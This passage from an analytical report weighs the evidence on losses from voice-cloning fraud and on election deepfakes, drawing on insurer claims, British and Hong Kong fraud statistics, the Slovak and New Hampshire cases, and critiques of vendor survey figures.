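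The results range from $4 million to $850 million, a factor of about 200. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's "true" cost of $148 billion for all online crime, which hides this kind of uncertainty by using a single multiplier. Even $850 million is little more than 1 per cent of Gallup's $68 billion. Scams that clone a relative's voice would account for a tenth of American scam losses only if the $5 million figure were too low by a factor of more than 1,300.

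The FTC's 2018 figure of $41 million in reported losses to family and friend impostors allows a rough check from a different starting point. The check assumes that reported losses were about the same in 2025, which is a guess based on the flat number of reports since 2021. Gallup found that 10 per cent of scams are reported to the FTC, while the dollar totals imply that nearly a quarter of the money lost is reported. The full loss to family and friend impostors would then be between $175 million and $410 million. If a fifth of that went to callers using cloned voices, they took $35 million to $82 million, which is near the middle of the earlier range.

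All of these are estimates of loss, not of uplift, which neither complaint files nor Gallup's questions measure.

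## What insurers, banks and regulators have recorded

Before reimbursing a loss, insurers and banks check how much money left the account, where it went and how much came back, so their records of the payment are more reliable than a complaint. Their accounts of the voice are not necessarily more reliable, because they usually learn about the call from the person who took it.

### How a cloned voice becomes an insurance claim

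A company that pays an impostor may claim on its cyber insurance, which mainly covers attacks on computer systems, or on its crime insurance, which covers theft and fraud. Neither may cover a fraud that uses a cloned voice, because nobody has to break into a computer and an authorised employee sends the money. *Deepfake deception*, a guide from the law firm Kennedys, explains that cyber policies often require a failure of network security, and that definitions of phishing may require a compromised email account. Claiming on older crime policies can be just as difficult. In a discussion published by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, David Anderson blamed wording that predates deepfakes.

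Insurers fill the gap with social engineering cover, which pays when someone tricks an employee into sending money. It often has a lower limit than the rest of the policy, so the payout may be much smaller than the amount stolen.

The insurer Coalition pays for cloned-voice frauds under its ordinary cover for funds transfer fraud. Coalition's *Active Insurance is Built to Dominate the AI Risk Landscape* (2026) gives the example of an employee who wires $100,000 on instructions given in an AI-generated copy of the chief financial officer's voice. The same clause covers the loss if an employee is fooled by an email. The payout doesn't depend on whether the voice was synthetic, which is good for customers but gives claims staff little reason to find out. Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* reports Panos Leledakis, who runs the IFA Academy, as saying that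 most insurers were not publicly labelling such losses as AI incidents, and that many were quietly treating them as extensions of cyber, fraud and other existing risks.

### What the claims contain

At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026*, Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* and Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* all draw on the insurers' own claims. The At-Bay and Resilience reports give no count of claims involving cloned voices, and neither do the findings that Coalition highlights.

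| Insurer and period | Customers | Share of claims | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-Bay, 2025 | Mostly under $500 million in revenue | Financial fraud, 30% | $285,000 stolen |
| Coalition, 2025 | More than 100,000 policyholders worldwide | Email compromise and transfer fraud together, 58% | A$159,000 lost in transfer fraud that began with email compromise |
| Resilience, first half of 2026 | Average revenue of $2.04 billion | Transfer fraud, 4.7% | Not given |

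The shares are not comparable because Coalition counts mailbox break-ins as email compromise even when they lead to no fraudulent payment. In 2024, fewer than 30 per cent of its email compromise claims involved transfer fraud, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

At-Bay attributes the continued growth in financial fraud partly to generative AI, but the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. The frequency of these claims, indexed to 100 in 2021, reached 140 in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of November that year. Since 2023, when voice cloning became cheap and convincing, the index has risen only from 155 to 158. The average theft grew over those two years from $199,000 to $285,000. More persuasive fraudsters could have caused that increase, but so could a few very large cases, as the largest single theft rose from a little over $5 million to $9.65 million.

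In 2025, 82 per cent of At-Bay's financial fraud claims began with an email. Some of these could also have involved cloned voices, because an email can lead to a call. The Arup fraud, for example, would be counted as email fraud because it began with an email. At-Bay does not list the telephone among the ways a fraud can begin, so the lack of any mention of cloned voices is not evidence that they are rare.

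Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) also reports that 39 per cent of transfer frauds involved no confirmed email compromise. In 20 per cent of all transfer frauds, criminals sent instructions straight to a bank without dealing with an employee, a change Coalition links to stolen login details. The remaining cases without a confirmed email compromise could involve phone calls, including calls with cloned voices, but they could also involve emails from a lookalike address.

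Resilience traced 85.3 per cent of incurred losses in the first half of 2026 to people who believed a false voice, message or request, up from 17.7 per cent two years earlier. It says that AI's clearest effect so far has been to make such deception more convincing. However, most of those losses came from extortion, chiefly ransomware, which often starts with a fake software update or a stolen password. Extortion made up 73 per cent of all losses, and transfer fraud only 9.2 per cent.

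The increase also largely results from how Resilience calculates the shares. In early 2024, attacks on customers' suppliers caused 81.5 per cent of losses, leaving only 18.5 per cent for all other causes. By 2026 they caused 2.3 per cent. Excluding those attacks, the share of losses due to deception fell from 96 to 87 per cent.

Resilience describes one fraud with cloned voices in detail. The chief financial officer of a small financial firm joined an audio-only Microsoft Teams meeting and heard what sounded like the chief executive and a well-known lawyer discussing an urgent acquisition. The fake chief executive then told the officer to wire the money. Resilience says the attackers had trained their software on hours of public recordings, but doesn't explain how it knows this. Resilience recovered the whole sum through the banks.

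The same report states that no losses among Resilience's customers can be attributed to AI. Both statements can be true if Resilience counts only unrecovered money as a loss. Its figures would then omit a fraud in which the voices fooled the victim but the money was recovered.

### What new policy terms reveal

Insurers have begun to write deepfakes into their policies, which could show that they expect larger losses. In December 2025, Coalition announced a "Deepfake Response Endorsement", a policy addition that pays for forensic analysis, legal work to remove a fake, and public relations help. It concerns damage to a company's reputation, not stolen money. Daniel Woods, a researcher at Coalition, told Andrews that the company was getting ahead of a problem likely to become more widespread. Insurtech Insights reported that an earlier endorsement had explicitly extended transfer fraud cover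 to instructions sent by deepfake.

Coalition's willingness to treat cloned voices as ordinary fraud is weak evidence that it expects to manage the cost, because an insurer that expected ruinous losses would probably exclude them or charge much more. But Coalition also uses this cover to attract customers. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes AI exclusions that other insurers introduced ahead of renewals in 2026. These exclusions address AI risks in general, including mistakes by a company's own software, so they are little evidence about voice cloning in particular. They could also make future claims data less complete, because policyholders may not report losses that no policy covers.

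The insurer Chubb describes deepfake and AI-enabled fraud as "escalating rapidly". This is an outlook and doesn't measure how much anyone has paid, as a claims total would.

### Suspicious activity reports in the United States

American banks must file suspicious activity reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, when they suspect certain crimes. In November 2024, FinCEN (2024) issued an alert about fraud involving deepfakes, a term it applied to synthetic images, video, audio and text. It had seen an increase since 2023 in reports describing suspected deepfakes, but gave no number.

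Most of the alert concerns how criminals used AI to open accounts for moving money (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2024), a different step of fraud from the one that cloned voices help with. The increase was particularly in fake identity documents, according to RegReport's *Reports of suspected fraud using deepfake media* (2024). The alert also covered deepfake voices in family emergency scams (Kennedy, 2024). Banks are much less likely to detect those, because they can examine a passport that a customer uploads but don't hear the scam call.

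FinCEN asked banks to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any report involving a deepfake, according to American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise*. FinCEN can count these reports, but the total would combine forged documents with cloned voices, and suspicions with confirmed cases. It would also probably rise at first simply because banks had learned to use the term.

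### Impersonation in British bank data

British banks have better figures on impersonation. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade body, collects confirmed cases from its members using agreed definitions, and doesn't estimate unreported cases. It counts each defrauded account as a case, and its losses include money that victims later got back.

Two of its categories cover authorised fraud, in which the victim sends the money. In police or bank impersonation, the caller typically tells the victim to move savings to a "safe account". In CEO fraud, someone poses as a senior member of the victim's organisation. In telephone banking fraud, which is unauthorised, a criminal uses stolen details to get into an account by telephone and transfers the money himself.

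| Year | Police or bank impersonation | CEO fraud | Telephone banking fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £90.9m (21,177 cases) | £4.8m (357) | £16.1m (7,490) |
| 2021 | £137.3m (29,406) | £12.7m (461) | £15.5m (4,623) |
| 2022 | £109.8m (16,948) | £13.4m (432) | £14.7m (3,076) |
| 2023 | £78.9m (10,594) | £11.6m (411) | £17.6m (3,711) |
| 2024 | £67.9m (7,789) | £11.9m (277) | £16.7m (3,733) |
| 2025 | £55.5m (6,016) | £5.6m (197) | £7.9m (2,904) |

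CEO fraud is the best test of the warnings about cloned bosses, and losses from it fell by more than half in 2025, to £5.6 million. UK Finance doesn't record whether a voice was synthetic, but the total includes every method, so cloned voices can't account for more than £5.6 million of recorded CEO fraud losses. A single fraud the size of Arup's, roughly £20 million, would have more than tripled the total. The category leaves out scams that clone a supplier's voice, which would count as invoice fraud (£41.3 million), and frauds that companies didn't report.

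Police and bank impersonation is a weaker test of harm from voice cloning because the victim doesn't know how the caller should sound. Cases have fallen by 80 per cent since 2021, although the average loss has nearly doubled, from about £4,700 to £9,200. Less reporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because British rules have required banks to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud since October 2024, which gives victims a strong reason to come forward. UK Finance thinks publicity and warnings during payments probably caused the decline, so these figures can't show how many cases there would have been without them.

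Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* (2026) reported 18 per cent more police and bank impersonation cases in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. However, the bank's total impersonation cases fell by 3 per cent over the year to June.

Total losses to authorised fraud in Britain still rose by 19 per cent in 2025, to £576.4 million. Investment, purchase, romance and advance fee scams all reached record levels. Some fake investment advertisements may use a celebrity's cloned voice, but UK Finance does not count these cases separately. Its report discusses AI's role only in a foreword by BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection.

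Family emergency scams have no category of their own either. UK Finance's definition of "other" impersonation covers people who claim to represent an organisation, such as a utility or government department. Santander UK (2026) reported that its customers lost £160,000 to one type of family emergency scam, "Hi Dad" scams, in the first half of 2026, out of about £36 million lost to all authorised scams. These scams typically arrive as text messages from a supposed child with a new phone, so even this small sum may include little voice fraud.

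### Voice checks at banks

Tests supported the early warnings that a cloned voice might get past banks' voice checks. But a thief might still need other account details, and the tests did not show how often anyone would try.

British losses do not show the predicted wave of break-ins. Telephone banking fraud cost £7.9 million in 2025, the lowest figure UK Finance has ever reported, and that total includes thefts that involved no cloned voice. UK Finance says voice recognition remains effective but acknowledges that fewer people now bank by telephone. The total could exclude a theft in which someone used a clone to reset a password and then took the money through an app, because UK Finance would count that as mobile banking fraud. But combined losses from telephone, internet and mobile banking fraud also fell, by 27 per cent to £104.4 million. These figures cover only successful thefts, so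 they don't show how many attempts with cloned voices the banks blocked.

### Hong Kong's separate count

Hong Kong's police have kept separate figures for deepfake fraud since 2023. By the end of May 2024 they had recorded three cases, according to the Hong Kong government. In the first, a gang used face-swapping software to apply for loans worth HK$200,000. The second was the HK$200 million Arup fraud. In the third, a fake executive on a video call got an employee of a trading company to send nearly HK$4 million. The Arup fraud made up about 98 per cent of the total amount across the three cases.

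Police had a category for these cases, so a count of three is evidence that they had identified few. But the government, in its reply, defined deepfakes as synthetic images. If police applied that definition strictly, they would not have counted a cloned voice on an ordinary phone call.

A few cases can change a city's total losses. Lo (2024) reported that the number of online scams in Hong Kong rose by less than 1 per cent in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37 per cent, to HK$2.2 billion. A police insider partly blamed two deepfake cases for the rise in losses. If these were the Arup and trading company cases, they accounted for about a third of the increase.

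Hong Kong's largest fraud of the first nine months of 2025 also involved a deepfake. Scammers impersonated an acquaintance of the victim and diverted HK$145 million in virtual assets, according to The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025). That was 2.6 per cent of the HK$5.64 billion lost in 32,142 fraud cases. RTHK's *Scams see first drop since 2019* (2026) reported that deception cases fell by 2.9 per cent over the whole year.

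Police do not keep a similar count for blackmail, the offence that might cover a fake kidnapping. In July 2026, a legislator asked how many blackmail cases had involved deepfakes. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11* (2026) gave a total of 2,143 blackmail cases since January 2025 but no breakdown, explaining that AI was a tool for committing the offence and not a category of crime.

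## Cloned voices in elections and politics

Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence to judge whether a cloned voice changed an election, because nobody records why a person voted for one party or stayed at home. Stolen payments are easier to study because banks and police can trace them.

### From a recording to a result

Warnings about elections assume a chain of five events, and each needs its own evidence.

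| Event | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|
| Someone makes a fake with cloning software | A confession, the original file or a forensic analysis |
| The fake reaches voters | A count of the different people who heard it, including in private messages |
| They believe it | A survey of people who heard it, taken soon afterwards |
| They vote differently or stay at home | A comparison with similar people who did not hear it |
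| The change decides the outcome | The number of changed votes, set against the margin that mattered |

The number of people affected falls quickly at each step from hearing a recording to acting on it. If 100,000 voters hear it, 30 per cent believe it, and 5 per cent of those change what they do, the recording affects 1,500 votes. If an ordinary written rumour would have changed 1,000 of those votes anyway, cloning accounts for the other 500.

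### Slovakia, September 2023

Slovakia's parliamentary election took place on 30 September 2023. The two leading parties were Smer, whose leader Robert Fico wanted to end military aid to Ukraine, and the pro-European Progressive Slovakia (PS), led by Michal Šimečka. Two days before the vote, a fake two-minute recording appeared in which Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the election.

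In *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reconstructed how the deepfake spread. Someone created the video file after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwarded it from a private account to his public channel on the messaging app Telegram. It could not be traced further back than that private account. At about three o'clock Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook. The police warned the public about fake recordings an hour later, and the news agency AFP published a rebuttal shortly before ten that evening.

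The recording came out during the legal silence before the vote, when Slovak media may not discuss the election. Chesney and Citron had described a very similar case in 2018, a fake released too late for the candidate to answer. But the silence didn't prevent a rebuttal the same day, and Šimečka himself called the recording "colossal, blatant stupidity".

Experts agreed that the recording was fake, and AFP pointed to its unnatural intonation. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst who examined it, said it was impossible to tell which AI technique its maker had used. The sound was so poor that the video carried subtitles.

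Marček's posts drew about 50,000 views. AFP's fact-checker put the total at more than 100,000, plus 30,000 for a post on Instagram, and Harabin's channel added 13,000. *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, from CEDMO, a Central European group that monitors disinformation, reports the 100,000 views as 100,000 people, although one person can view a post several times. However, nobody counted how many people received the recording by email or WhatsApp.

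The evidence on how many listeners believed the recording is anecdotal. Tódová first dismissed it as implausible, then heard from friends whose university-educated colleagues had believed it and were sharing it, GIJN reported. The police at first thought it too unconvincing to justify a criminal investigation, according to CEDMO, but a prosecutor has since made them reopen the case twice. Surveys found that 53 per cent of Slovaks already thought someone might manipulate the election. That probably made the recording easier to believe, but few of the people who already distrusted PS would have voted for it anyway.

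Six polls that finished between 24 and 26 September gave Smer an average lead of 1.4 percentage points over PS, Šimečka's party, although the case for a large effect rests mainly on the common claim that Šimečka was ahead in the polls and then lost. Two of the six had PS ahead by 0.3 points, and one had Smer ahead by 6.5. Smer won by 5.0 points, with 22.9 per cent to 18.0. *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia* (Deloy, 2023) described the victory as forecast by the polls, but by a larger margin than expected.

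The exit polls suggest that the remaining 3.6 points can be explained without the recording. Two firms questioned people on election day, after the recording had spread, and both put PS ahead, by 0.9 and 1.6 points. They underestimated Smer's margin over PS by about six points. An accurate exit poll would have picked up any votes the recording had already changed, so the likelier explanation is that the firms reached too few Smer voters. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) points out that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters. If the same problem caused an error even two-thirds as large in the earlier polls, it would account for all 3.6 points.

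The small number of recorded views is another difficulty. Smer beat PS by 147,881 votes. If the parties had otherwise tied, about 74,000 people would have had to switch from PS to Smer to produce that lead. That is more than half of all recorded views, even if each view came from a different voter.

The election also determined whether Fico could form a majority coalition. His three-party coalition had 79 of the 150 seats, and its smallest member, the nationalist SNS, cleared the 5 per cent threshold for entering parliament by about 18,600 votes. Had it fallen short, Fico's Smer and its larger partner Hlas would have won roughly 73 seats, three short of a majority. A recording about election rigging could conceivably have moved that many votes towards a nationalist party. There is no evidence that it did, but polls whose estimates of the lead are uncertain by about four points either way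 could not detect an effect of this size, 0.6 per cent of the vote.

*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues that the recording played a key role by rousing disenchanted voters, but describes its analysis as speculative. Haughton, Malova and Deegan-Krause (2023), political scientists who study Slovakia, instead treated the result as a product of domestic politics in *Four factors that shaped Slovakia’s election*. De Nadal and Jančárik cite low trust in institutions, long-standing sympathy for Russia and weariness with the war in Ukraine as factors. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the election.

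These factors explain why Fico was popular, but they don't rule out that the recording had a small additional effect. De Nadal and Jančárik object to the argument that such fakes matter little because few people see misinformation online. They point out that private messaging hides how many people a fake reaches, and that prominent politicians shared this one.

Press accounts were often more certain. The Times (2023) reported that the effect on the result was "still not clear", but about six weeks later The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) said that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election. No new measurement of votes supported this claim, but GIJN's guide for journalists repeated it as fact in 2024.

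### New Hampshire, January 2024

The evidence of how the fake Biden call was made is much firmer, because the people who made it confessed. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the Democratic nomination. Kramer hired a New Orleans street magician, who said the audio took him 20 minutes and $1 to make, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. Geoffrey Starks, a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, put the cost of the recording at $150 (*Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks*, 2024). Kramer said he paid $500 to have the calls sent, according to Reuters' *Consultant fined $6M for Biden fake robocalls*.

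The calls went out on 21 January 2024, two days before the state's primary. They displayed the telephone number of Kathy Sullivan, a former state party official. GovTech reports that an estimated 5,000 voters were called. The FCC found that one telephone company, Lingo Telecom, carried 2,000 of the calls and wrongly certified, at the highest level of assurance, that the caller was entitled to use the number.

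The calls went to 5,000 people and could not have changed who won. Biden beat Phillips by more than 50,000 votes, even though his supporters had to write in his name because it was not on the ballot.

It is harder to tell whether the calls kept anyone at home. New Hampshire's secretary of state had predicted about 88,000 Democratic ballots, and voters cast more than 120,000. This doesn't prove that the calls failed, because a forecast that was off by more than 30,000 is too imprecise to show whether a few hundred people stayed home. A better test would compare the voting records of the people Kramer called with those of similar Democrats he did not call. This is possible in principle because American states record who voted, though not for whom. Even then, 5,000 calls would be too few to detect a very small effect.

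The cloning may also have added little. The message was a fixed recording, so Kramer could have hired a human impressionist instead, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* points out. The paper adds that the call could work only on someone willing to believe that the president was personally phoning to ask them not to vote.

The FCC (2024) responded quickly, ruling on 8 February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main American law on automated calls. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI (2024)*, a legal alert, explains that the ruling puts these voices under the same restrictions as other artificial or prerecorded voices, which callers may lawfully use on certain conditions. The FCC's announcement went further than the ruling by calling AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, and many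 headlines repeated that.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act (Covington, *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls*, 2024), so his punishment did not depend on that ruling. CyberScoop reported that officials charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls with a false number, then doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Kramer would have broken the same law if he had used a human mimic. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the FCC first sought (WBUR, 2024).

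New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression, a felony, and for impersonating a candidate. In June 2025 a jury acquitted him on all charges, although he admitted that he had organised the calls (Ramer, 2025, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). His lawyers argued that the vote was not a real primary because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. The verdict therefore gives no reason to doubt that the voice was cloned. Kramer maintained that he had organised the calls, the best-documented use of a cloned voice against American voters, to draw attention to the danger of AI in campaigns.

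### Counts across elections

Two famous cases can't show how common such fakes are. For that, several groups have tried to collect every example they could find.

In an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found no deceptive intent in 39 cases, including one in which a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. They estimated that content similar to each of the 39 deceptive items could have been made without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars.

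That estimate is a direct attempt to measure the saving from AI, which few other studies have made. But it covers only the cost of one item. It doesn't measure how quickly someone could make hundreds, or whether the cheaper methods would have been as convincing. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted before the elections that AI would cause no flood of misinformation, so they were assessing their own forecast. Other people's counts support them on one point, that fakes made without AI were more common. During the American campaign, the News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited or slowed-down video, seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one.

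The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, reported in May 2024 that it had found signs of AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. It later identified 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. It found no evidence that AI disinformation had measurably changed a result. For the May report, it checked whether candidates had done much better or worse than the polls predicted. This method could detect a landslide caused by a fake, but not a one-point shift.

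Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, said in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. The figure has a clear denominator, which most others lack. But Meta has an interest in a low number, and the figure excludes anything the fact-checkers didn't see, including telephone calls and encrypted messages.

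*When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025) argues that all such collections contain too little data to support a conclusion either way. The team, at New York University, asked political consultants for examples and received very few. Research assistants then searched the advertising archives of Meta and Google by hand for a small grey line of text marking an advertisement as digitally created, because the archives' downloadable data did not include it. The team ended up with 71 examples. A Purdue University team, which also counted posts by ordinary users, found just under 500, going back to 2017.

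These totals mix audio with pictures, video and text, so none of them is a count of cloned voices. They also depend on journalists or researchers noticing an item, and a robocall to a few thousand people is easier to miss than a picture that a presidential candidate posts. PolitiFact noted that the Biden call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Many reporters and officials were looking for another such call, so this is some evidence against a large number of undetected cases in the United States.

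The evidence on the November 2026 midterm elections covers only the campaign. In April, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described plenty of synthetic political content, and state laws that mostly require campaigns to disclose their use of AI but don't limit it. The article doesn't separate cloned voices from other fakes or measure their effect on votes, so the midterms are not yet evidence for or against the warnings about audio.

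### Whether a small effect would be visible

*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence, concludes that the predicted outsized effects of generative AI did not occur in 2024, and that earlier research gave good reason to expect this. Persuading voters is difficult by any method. The review cites 49 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. A fake must also compete for attention with everything else voters see. Making it more realistic has a limited effect, because people who want to believe a story will accept a crude fake, and others will ask who published it.

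This is a strong argument against expecting large effects, but the comparison with advertising is imperfect. Viewers know that an advertisement comes from a campaign, whereas they may take a supposedly secret recording as evidence, and it may contain a scandal they haven't heard before. *Don't Panic Yet* acknowledges that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate. A low-profile primary or a legally required campaign silence before an election fits that description better than the last month of an American presidential campaign.

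Raza accepts that no deepfake video is known to have decided an election in 2024, but deliberately limits the claim to video. Raza argues that where synthetic media has plausibly affected an outcome, it has been audio, and that the Slovak recording is the leading candidate. The Slovak case is the strongest available, and an effect is plausible, but the evidence that the recording decided the election is weak.

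Researchers would also struggle to detect a small effect if there were one. Suppose a recording lowers a party's support from 20 to 19.5 per cent among the people who hear it. To detect that reliably, a survey would need about 100,000 people who had heard it and 100,000 similar people who had not. Few countries conduct surveys of that size. People who hear a fake also usually differ from those who don't, because they follow different politicians and belong to different chat groups.

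The record is good evidence that cloned voices did not cause frequent, large upsets, which would have produced results far outside the polls in many countries, but it is poor evidence about shifts of half a percentage point. Shifts that small would change the result only in very close races, where many other things could also have decided it.

### Impersonating officials

Cloned voices have also been used against politicians and officials outside election campaigns. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been posing as senior American officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages since April. Many of the targets were current or former senior officials, or people they knew. The impostors built trust and then tried to get into the target's personal accounts, which they could use to approach that person's contacts. The FBI did not say how many victims there were or estimate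 the damage.

The following month, someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable, the impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice in voicemails left for at least two of them on the messaging app Signal. An American official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated.

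With voicemails, as with the short recordings in family emergency scams, the impostors didn't have to answer questions. Few of the early election warnings described this kind of attack, though Lyrebird's mention of "misleading diplomats" in 2017 came close. The attack needs to fool only one person with access to something valuable, so arguments about the difficulty of persuading an electorate don't apply. It is still uncertain how much voice cloning helps, because the same impostors also sent ordinary text messages, and a false name on a messaging account may have much of the same effect as a cloned voice.

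### Dismissing real recordings

Farid, Chesney and Citron also predicted a "liar's dividend" for politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, a set of five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw reports of real scandals in which politicians had said something damaging, and some also saw a statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation. The false denial raised support for the politician when participants read a written report of the scandal, but had little or no effect when they could watch a video of the remarks.

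The experiments did not test audio recordings. Audio gives a listener more evidence than a written report but no face or setting to check, so a denial might work better against it than against video. The video result could also weaken as convincing fakes become more familiar, since players in Müller and Choong's listening game rejected more real clips in 2026 than in 2021.

In April 2023, recordings surfaced in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He said the recordings were machine-generated. The news site Rest of World asked forensic researchers to examine two clips. They considered the second authentic but were less sure about the first, which was noisy. Thiagarajan stayed in the government but lost the finance ministry the next month, so his denial did not fully protect him.

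## How vendor statistics on voice-cloning harm are made

Most of the widely quoted figures on voice-cloning fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. These vendor statistics tend to be much larger than anything in complaint files or bank data. They could still be right, because a company that screens phone calls may detect attacks that nobody reports. But many measure something different from what readers assume, and some conflict with other figures from the same company.

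### One in four people, and 77 per cent of victims

The most repeated survey results come from *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) by McAfee, which sells security software. In April 2023 a market research firm emailed invitations to an online questionnaire, and 7,054 adults in seven countries completed it, about 1,000 in each.

The questionnaire asked, "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Ten per cent answered that it had happened to them, and 15 per cent that it had happened to someone they knew. McAfee added these together to get "a quarter of adults".

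The two answers are hard to reconcile. Suppose each respondent would hear if any of 16 friends and relatives experienced such a scam. If 1 per cent of people had experienced one, 15 per cent of respondents (1 − 0.99¹⁶) would know a victim. If 10 per cent had, 81 per cent would. McAfee's 15 per cent therefore suggests a rate nearer 1 per cent than 10 per cent, unless victims told hardly anyone.

It is also unclear how respondents knew that a voice was synthetic. In the same survey, 70 per cent said they could not tell a cloned voicemail from a real one or weren't sure they could.

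McAfee then reports that 77 per cent of "all victims" lost money, without defining a victim. The figure would mean the scam succeeds remarkably often if victims include everyone who received such a call, but it is unsurprising if they include only people the caller deceived. The five testimonials McAfee uses to illustrate its findings come from readers' comments under an FTC consumer alert, and none describes anyone losing money. McAfee's later survey, *State of the Scamiverse 2025* (2025), reports that 87 per cent of people "targeted by a scam" lost money. Most people with a phone receive scam messages, so this can't be the share of all targets who lost money.

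The American results allow a check against complaint records. Fourteen per cent of American respondents said an AI voice scam had happened to them. If 77 per cent of those lost money, as in the whole sample, then

14% × 77% × 260 million adults ≈ 28 million people

had paid by April 2023. The FTC received about 71,000 reports of family and friend impostors in 2022 and 2023 together. Even if every one of those reports had involved a cloned voice, only one victim in about 400 would have complained, whereas Gallup found that people report about one scam in ten to the FTC. McAfee itself described the scam as a threat that had emerged in the first months of 2023.

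The claim that three seconds of audio gives an "85% match" comes from the same document. McAfee's researchers copied a colleague's voice with a free tool and estimated the likeness themselves. They graded clones as low (under 60 per cent), medium (60 to 85) or high (85 or more), so 85 per cent is the minimum for their top grade. The listening experiments with independent volunteers are much better evidence of how well clones deceive people.

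### Truecaller's quarter of Americans

Truecaller, which makes a caller ID app, commissioned an online survey of 1,614 American adults in February and March 2026. *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (Lindberg, 2026) reports that 74.5 per cent had been the target of a scam call or text in the past year, 29.7 per cent had received a deepfake voice call and 24.8 per cent had lost money. Gallup surveyed a random sample at almost the same time and found that about 6 per cent had personally lost money to any kind of scam in 2025.

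Part of the gap comes from the denominator. Lindberg also reports that 53 per cent of those who lost money had received a deepfake call, compared with 22 per cent of those who were targeted but kept their money. If the 24.8 per cent is a share of targeted people, the overall share with a deepfake call should be

24.8% × 53% + 75.2% × 22% = 29.7%

which is exactly the published figure. If the 24.8 per cent were a share of all adults, the same sum would give 24.1 per cent. So the article's "one in four" and "nearly one in three" are almost certainly shares of the people targeted, although it presents them as shares of Americans. The share of all adults who lost money is then 74.5% × 24.8%, or 18.5 per cent. That is still three times Gallup's figure, even though Gallup asked about every kind of scam and Truecaller only about calls and texts.

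The survey can't show, as Lindberg concludes, that deepfakes "more than double the likelihood that a scam succeeds". It doesn't establish that the deepfake call was the one that cost the victim money, and people who have lost money may be more likely to decide that a voice was fake.

Careless answers could also produce the pattern without any real effect. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 targeted people, 100 tick "yes" to everything. Among the other 900, 10 per cent lost money and 20 per cent received a deepfake call, with no connection between the two. The survey would record 190 people who reported losing money, of whom 118, or 62 per cent, also reported a deepfake call. Among the 810 who reported no loss, the share would be 20 per cent.

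### Why surveys exaggerate rare crimes

Florêncio and Herley (2011), both then at Microsoft Research, explain in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* why estimates from such surveys are usually too high. They begin with surveys of sexual behaviour, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male ones. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the averages must match. Most of the discrepancy comes from a few men who claim a very large number of partners.

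Fraud surveys have the same weakness, and they have no second group to check the results against. A victim can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report less than zero, so large errors push the average up. In a survey of 1,000 people representing 200 million, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. The FTC excluded two answers from its 2006 identity theft survey of nearly 5,000 people because they would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total.

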